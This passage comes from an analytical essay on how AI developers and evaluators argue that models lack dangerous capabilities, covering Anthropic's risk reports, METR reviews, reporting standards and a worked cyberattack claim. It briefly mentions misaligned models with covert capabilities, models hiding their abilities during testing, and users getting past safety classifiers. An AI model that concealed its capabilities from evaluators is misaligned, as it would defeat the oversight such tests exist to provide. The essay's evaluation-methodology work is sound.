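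Developers have since relied less on inability alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misaligned models (those that might pursue harmful aims of their own) into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several others concern the likelihood of misalignment and the safeguards that would limit the harm, and one is that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat. The report also lists as a limitation that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

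After a model crosses a capability threshold, a developer can still argue from safeguards, but that argument needs its own evidence. Claiming that classifiers would stop the model from helping is still an absence claim, now about what users can get past the classifiers rather than what the model can do. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

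### Raising the threshold from known weapons to novel ones

By 2026, the biological threshold that Anthropic was trying to rule out had moved up. For Claude Mythos Preview, the question was whether the model could help create *novel* weapons. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the tests, lists the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that it could not:

- More than a dozen experts questioned the model. Their median rating of its help was 2 out of 4. They found that it saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights.
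- In an uplift trial on virology protocols, participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol.
- In a trial about catastrophic scenarios, the judges found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much better because of the model.

The model also scored 0.81 and 0.94 on long virology tasks. If these are the same tasks as in 2025, with the same scoring, both results are above the old rule-in line of 0.80. The negative finding therefore covers fewer abilities than the one for Claude Sonnet 4 did. The experts identified specific weaknesses that help define which abilities it covers, such as poor strategic judgement and trouble telling workable approaches from unworkable ones.

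The comparison with earlier models shows improvement, but earlier models can't serve as positive controls, because Anthropic didn't think they had the capability either. There is no comparison with a specialist team that could develop a novel agent. Nobody would ask such a team to develop one, but it could attempt the same protocol trial. If its members also averaged several critical errors, the model's average of 4.3 would be much less reassuring.

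### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The August *Risk Report* also contained a negative finding about AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the threshold in Anthropic's policy. It is reached only if the company observes *or expects* that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, rather than from other causes such as more computing power.

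Anthropic could no longer use its best task-based tests to rule out a capability, because the models had saturated them. The finding therefore depended on estimates of how fast research was going compared with an earlier period, not on how many items a model had failed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the public wording, which is that AI was speeding up the research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

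The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

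A speed-up of 1.97 is below 2, so the public statement was technically consistent with this indicator. But the indicator supported it poorly, because the uncertainty was much larger than the gap of 0.03. In May 2025, Anthropic had decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out ASL-3, even though that gap was 0.27. By the same standard, it would not have ruled out the AI research threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high. A report should therefore keep the claim that the risk is low separate from the claim that the model is below the threshold.

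METR published a broader study on the same day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main result: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

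The size of the speed-up depends on the comparison period. Anthropic's policy refers to a time before AI contributed much to research, but AI may already have helped somewhat by 2025. If AI had made progress 10% faster during METR's comparison period, a doubling since then would make progress 2.2 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

The conclusion also depends on which models are tested. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting acceleration. That explanation no longer worked once METR included Anthropic's internal models. Outsiders who test only public models are therefore sampling from the wrong population for a claim about how fast Anthropic's research is going.

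Outside reviewers with access can correct this, but their readers still have to trust them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

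On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Yet *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

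Zinner argues that the two statements are compatible, since the system card assesses one model while the filing concerns the company's future research. This follows from the word "or" in the policy, which means that to rule the threshold out, Anthropic would have to show that it neither observes a doubling nor expects one. Tests of a current model mainly address whether it observes a doubling, so even a strong negative result for Mythos 5.2 could not have ruled out the threshold for the company.

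METR's reviews have also led to changes. After METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, it published an updated review alongside the original and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR had more influence than Stein-Perlman had in 2025 because it could see a private version of the argument and discuss it with the people who wrote it.

### Whether evaluations can set an upper bound

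*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A success proves the model can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't prove it can't, because nobody can try every way of using the model. The jump from 5% to 100% on Meta's tests shows that this problem is practical as well as logical.

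Evaluators can argue for an upper bound on a model's capabilities without testing every task if they choose tasks that are easier than causing the harm. Anthropic made this argument about challenges in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a small program. Real targets run more complex software and receive frequent updates, so a model that can't solve the challenges is unlikely to carry out attacks on its own or to help experts much. The evaluator can then skip the hardest tasks, because a model that could do them could also do the easier ones.

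Ruling out a dangerous capability by showing that the model fails a necessary step works best when the model would have to act alone. If a person is involved, they may be able to do that step themselves. A model that can't write an exploit could still help a skilled attacker write convincing messages to employees, and a model that misreads laboratory images could still advise someone who reads them well. An uplift trial accounts for this better than a test of the model alone because it measures what the person and the model achieve together. Its results apply only to people like the participants, with similar time and resources.

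A capability is also easier to rule out when a model is far below the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic was much more confident that Opus 4 was below ASL-4, a threshold about substantial help to state weapons programmes. On four of six computational biology tests, all the models scored clearly below the rule-out line. On the other two, many outputs scored above it. Anthropic gave less weight to high scores that models could get by finding or remembering published answers, because the threat concerned new pathogens. It is fair to narrow the claim this way, just as it is fair to exclude Erdős problems with published solutions. But Anthropic described the leakage of published answers as small, so it may not explain all of the high scores.

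As models improve, fewer tests remain that they fail by a wide margin. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators can write harder tests, but failing a harder test is weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, since a dangerous model could fail it too.

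An upper bound on a model's capability seems defensible if it is limited to particular people, methods and a time period, and if the evaluator leaves a margin for the gains that better elicitation usually brings. It would need to be reassessed whenever someone finds a much better method. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can respond by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. It can't take back parameters it has already published, so for a published model it needs a bound that will hold against methods nobody has invented yet.

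## What an evaluation report should say about its test population

Readers can judge a negative finding only if the report states which tasks the model failed and how the evaluator chose them. Reporting standards published since 2025 cover much of this, including item counts, prompts, tools and human scores for comparison. Even the most detailed standard does not require a count of the test items that may fall outside the claim's scope.

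### What the standards require

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A reviewer marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied by a developer's report.

In July 2026, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published guidance for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). The two documents compare as follows:

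| | STREAM | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| **Test population** | Number of items, how the evaluator chose any subset, and one sample item | A precise definition of what the test measures, its scope and what it leaves out |
| **Item validity** | Who wrote the answer key and whether anyone checked it | Inspect items by hand where possible; check automated grading against human judgement |
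| **Elicitation** | Model version, safeguards, prompts, tools and resource limits | Record every setting tried; keep the items used for tuning apart from the final ones |
| **Baselines** | Human scores, recruitment and test conditions, or a reason for having none | Consider human or AI baselines, depending on the purpose |
| **From result to conclusion** | Scores that would rule the capability in or out, and evidence that would have changed the conclusion | Not covered |

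STREAM's rule on scores is the most useful one for absence claims. Developers must say whether they decided which scores would count as evidence before running the test. In the standard's example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert-level skill, because the test is easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill.

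The same illustration includes the caveat that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers would not need. A model that got all of those questions wrong could score 85% on the relevant ones and still score just below 60% overall. STREAM requires developers to mention "major limitations" of this kind, but not to say how many questions they affect or to give a separate score for the relevant questions.

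STREAM also covers only how evaluations are reported. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can satisfy the standard even if the evaluation is highly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to notice the flaws. The standard doesn't cover uplift trials.

The International Network's guidance has a bigger gap. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, including when a failure shows that a capability is absent. It also doesn't cover tests of agents, which are systems that use tools and act over many steps.

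One of the guidance's rules weakens negative findings. Evaluators should use 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and report results only on the remaining 20–30%. With 300 items, that leaves 60 to 90. If the model fails them all, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3–5%, compared with 1% if it fails all 300. The guidance calls these percentages a rule of thumb, meant to stop evaluators from reporting scores that tuning has inflated. Tuning can't have inflated a score of zero, so if the model still fails the tuning items, there is a good case for counting those failures too.

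The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Its third appendix requires their evaluations to have internal validity, external validity (the results must carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must also use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that match what potential misusers could do, and minimise the risk that the model hides its abilities. Unlike a list of the prompts used, this requirement addresses the range of methods that an evaluation has to cover to rule out a capability.

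Signatories must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. But the Code mostly sets goals and lets developers decide which figures would show they have met them. Developers send the reports to the EU's AI Office and need not publish them in full. The European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

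*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. This is the most important distinction to make about a test population. GPT-3.5's benchmark accuracy on the 360 planning tasks described earlier was exactly zero, but its generalized accuracy could be as high as about 0.8%, assuming that the tasks are a random sample of the population. An evaluation report should say which kind of accuracy it gives, so that readers know whether the claim covers tasks that nobody ran.

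NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft set of voluntary practices, one of which is to report qualified claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports that practice but objects that the draft concentrates on accuracy and treats repeated runs mainly as a way to reduce uncertainty. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and recommend reporting how much the results vary on each one. Two models can have the same score even though one fails the same tasks every time and the other fails different tasks on each run. The claim that a model cannot do the tasks it failed might be true of the first model but not of the second.

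### How well published reports comply

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard that all three researchers had helped to write. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all predated STREAM.

Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 8 were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another 8 were only partially satisfied by any report. No report even partially satisfied the remaining 7, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

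Individual tests met fewer criteria than these totals suggest, because each report included details that the others left out. For any one test, the Claude report fully or partially satisfied no more than 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini report no more than 5 of 19.

In its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of a virology test where the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers recommend a harder version, where the model has to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The tie may only show that the easier version could no longer distinguish the two models, but readers could take it to mean that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI's report named the version it used but didn't explain how that choice might affect the result.

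Larger surveys find even less documentation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) groups about 100,000 published results by model, benchmark and scoring method. In 96.5% of the groups, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum output length, was missing. For tests of agents, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing. No benchmark had a link to a preregistration, a public plan written before the test.

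The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for. This probably overstates the problem, because they gathered the information automatically and found a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. They could have missed details that a developer gave in a long PDF.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scores some leading developers' documentation at about 80% for completeness, but most providers' at less than 60%. It uses language models to judge a model's documentation as a whole, so a developer can score well while omitting most of what a reader needs to assess a particular failed test.

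### Naming the population in advance

Psychologists had a similar problem with studies that tested a few dozen students and drew conclusions about people in general. In 2017, Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a "constraints on generality" statement. Authors would explain which populations they expect the finding to apply to and why, covering the materials, procedures and historical period as well as the participants.

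The researchers end the statement by saying they have no reason to believe the result depends on anything else. This makes the claim easier to refute, because if another team repeats the study and gets a different result, the original researchers can't easily blame a difference they had said would not matter.

In AI tests, the items and conditions correspond to the participants and procedures. An evaluator might write that a model's failure should hold for block-stacking puzzles with up to 20 blocks, whatever the blocks are called, but might not hold if the model can use a planning program. If the model then solves the puzzles when the blocks have different names, the evaluator has to accept this as a counterexample. Narrowing the claim afterward to exclude it would be monster-barring, as in the earlier examples.

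Authors often don't know what a result depends on, which weakens the proposal. They may list obvious limits, such as the language of the questions, and miss the one that matters. A statement near the end of a paper also does little good if the title still says that language models cannot plan. And naming a population doesn't make the test items a fair sample of it. A benchmark made of questions that earlier models got wrong, for example, is a poor sample of almost any population, so evaluators still have to explain how they chose the items.

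### Counting only failures where success was possible

Political scientists who study rare events need to choose negative cases. To explain revolutions, a researcher has to compare countries that had one with countries that didn't, but nearly every country in nearly every year had no revolution. Counting all of these negative cases makes almost any theory look successful, much as white shoes seem to support the claim that all ravens are black.

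James Mahoney and Gary Goertz proposed the "possibility principle" in 2004. A case without the outcome counts as negative only if the outcome was possible there. Otherwise it is irrelevant. They give two rules for deciding:

- **Inclusion:** a case is relevant if at least one of the proposed causes of the outcome is present.
- **Exclusion:** a case is irrelevant if it has a feature already known to prevent the outcome. This rule overrides the other one.

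The exclusion rule is easy to apply to test items. Success is impossible if a puzzle has no solution, the answer would exceed the output limit, or a hidden test requires a function name that can't be guessed. Failures on these items don't count, even if there are other strong reasons to include them.

The inclusion rule needs more adaptation for an AI test. It could require some evidence that a capable system would solve the item, such as a working reference solution or a person who solved it under the same conditions. The evaluator should apply both rules to every item before looking at the model's results. Excluding items only where the model failed would bias the score upwards, as in the audits of programming benchmarks described earlier.

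The main objection is that researchers may need the theory they are testing to judge what was possible. If the theory leaves out a real cause of revolutions, they will discard as irrelevant some countries where a revolution nearly happened. Possibility is also a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose a cutoff.

Both problems affect AI evaluation. An evaluator who considers an item possible only if some earlier model solved it will discard the hardest valid items. In August 2026, this rule would have excluded all 68 of the open conjectures that Bloom selected, yet 17 had been solved by the end of October. Mahoney and Goertz sort cases into positive, negative and irrelevant, but test items need a fourth category for those whose possibility or relevance nobody has established. The report should count these items separately, because leaving them out hides a judgement that readers might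 dispute.

### Matching the claim to the test

An evaluator can describe the test population perfectly and still draw a conclusion about something else. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief, give policymakers three questions to ask about any result:

1. What exactly is being claimed?
2. What was actually tested?
3. Do the two match?

The brief's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The test shows only that a model answered those questions. To claim from this that the model has general reasoning ability, a developer would have to show that answering them takes reasoning, and that the same reasoning works in other subjects. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the brief, criticises such "grand claims" based on narrow benchmarks.

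The brief is mainly about exaggerated claims of success, but the questions also apply to claims that a capability is absent. For these claims, answering the third question requires evidence for the linking hypothesis. For example, a low GPQA score is weak evidence that a model can't reason, because a model that reasons well but knows little chemistry would also do badly.

### Rewriting a claim about cyberattacks

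The summary of a safety report might include the sentence "The model cannot carry out multi-step cyberattacks." The sentence gives no date, which is a serious omission in this field. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in April that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step network attack. The sentence also doesn't identify the tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) explains that older benchmarks focused on isolated tasks, which reveal little about whether a model can chain many steps together.

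Government evaluators already write more carefully. CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, concluded that, as of a specific date, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 "probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model". CAISI hedged the claim and specified the comparison group.

Here is a fuller version of the claim about cyberattacks, with invented results for an imaginary model M:

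> We are 95% confident that model M, as tested on 2–13 November 2026, would complete fewer than 10% of the solvable attacks of ten or more steps that our network generator produces. M completes an attack if it reads a marked file on the last server in at least one of ten attempts. M had no refusal training and worked alone with a command line, standard hacking tools and 20 million tokens per attempt. Nobody defended the networks. We drew 60 attacks at random. M failed all 48 that we know to be in scope, and a professional tester completed each of them with the same tools. We excluded five attacks that had no route to the file. We could not determine whether the other seven have a shortcut that takes fewer than ten steps, and M completed one of them.

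If none of the seven unsettled attacks is in scope, M has 48 failures and no successes, and the upper bound on its success rate is 6.1%. In the worst case, only the one that M completed is in scope, which makes one success in 49 and raises the bound to 9.3%. The claim of "fewer than 10%" therefore holds whichever of the seven are in scope. The stricter claim that M fails *every* such attack depends entirely on whether the one it completed is in scope, so that is the attack to investigate first.

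Two kinds of evidence would refute parts of the rewritten claim:

- **A missed success.** If the logs show that M read the file in one of the 48 attacks, the statement that it failed all of them is false.
- **A higher success rate in a new sample.** Suppose another evaluator draws 48 new in-scope attacks from the same generator and tests the same version of M under the same conditions. If the true rate were 10%, M would have less than a 5% chance of completing nine or more. Nine successes would therefore be good evidence against the claim.

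Other discoveries would leave the claim without enough evidence to support it, though it might still be true. Suppose the professional tester had a network map for 20 of the 48 attacks and M did not. Those 20 attacks may have been impossible for M, and the remaining 28 failures give an upper bound of 10.1% even if all seven unsettled attacks are out of scope.

If M succeeds with better software or a human partner, the rewritten claim is unaffected, because it covers only M working alone with the stated tools. That success would count against the original sentence, which mentions no such limits.

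### What precision costs

The rewritten claim is more than ten times as long as the original, so few people will repeat it in full. A short summary could be "M completed none of 48 simulated network attacks in November 2026, and one of seven whose status is unclear", which describes what happened without claiming that M *cannot* do something.

Longer reports also take more time to write, often just before a release. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit this work with a three-page template, and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Reuel and colleagues are more doubtful about forms filled in by hand, because few evaluators have adopted them in the past. Their system collects the information automatically and offers a plain-language summary alongside the technical details. But whether an item is in scope is usually a judgement that nobody recorded, so software can't collect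 it.

Test items for dangerous capabilities are harder to disclose, because publishing them could help an attacker and future models might learn the answers in training. STREAM allows developers to black out sensitive parts of an example question, or to show the details to an independent body that then confirms them publicly. The same body could classify every item as in scope, out of scope or unsettled and publish only the totals. Readers would learn how much of the test was relevant without seeing the questions, though they would have to trust the body's judgement.

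A claim can also become too narrow to help anyone make a decision. A company deciding whether to release M wants to know whether criminals could use it against real networks over the next year, and has little interest in what M did alone on simulated networks during two weeks in November. The report should therefore give the broader conclusion as a separate claim and list the differences between the test and real use.

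How each difference affects the claim depends on whether it made the test easier or harder than real use. Nobody defended the simulated networks, so M's failure on them strengthens the case that it would also fail against a defended one. But M worked alone, which made the test harder than real use, since a criminal could help it past the step where it got stuck. To cover that case, the evaluator would need an uplift trial with people who have hacking experience.
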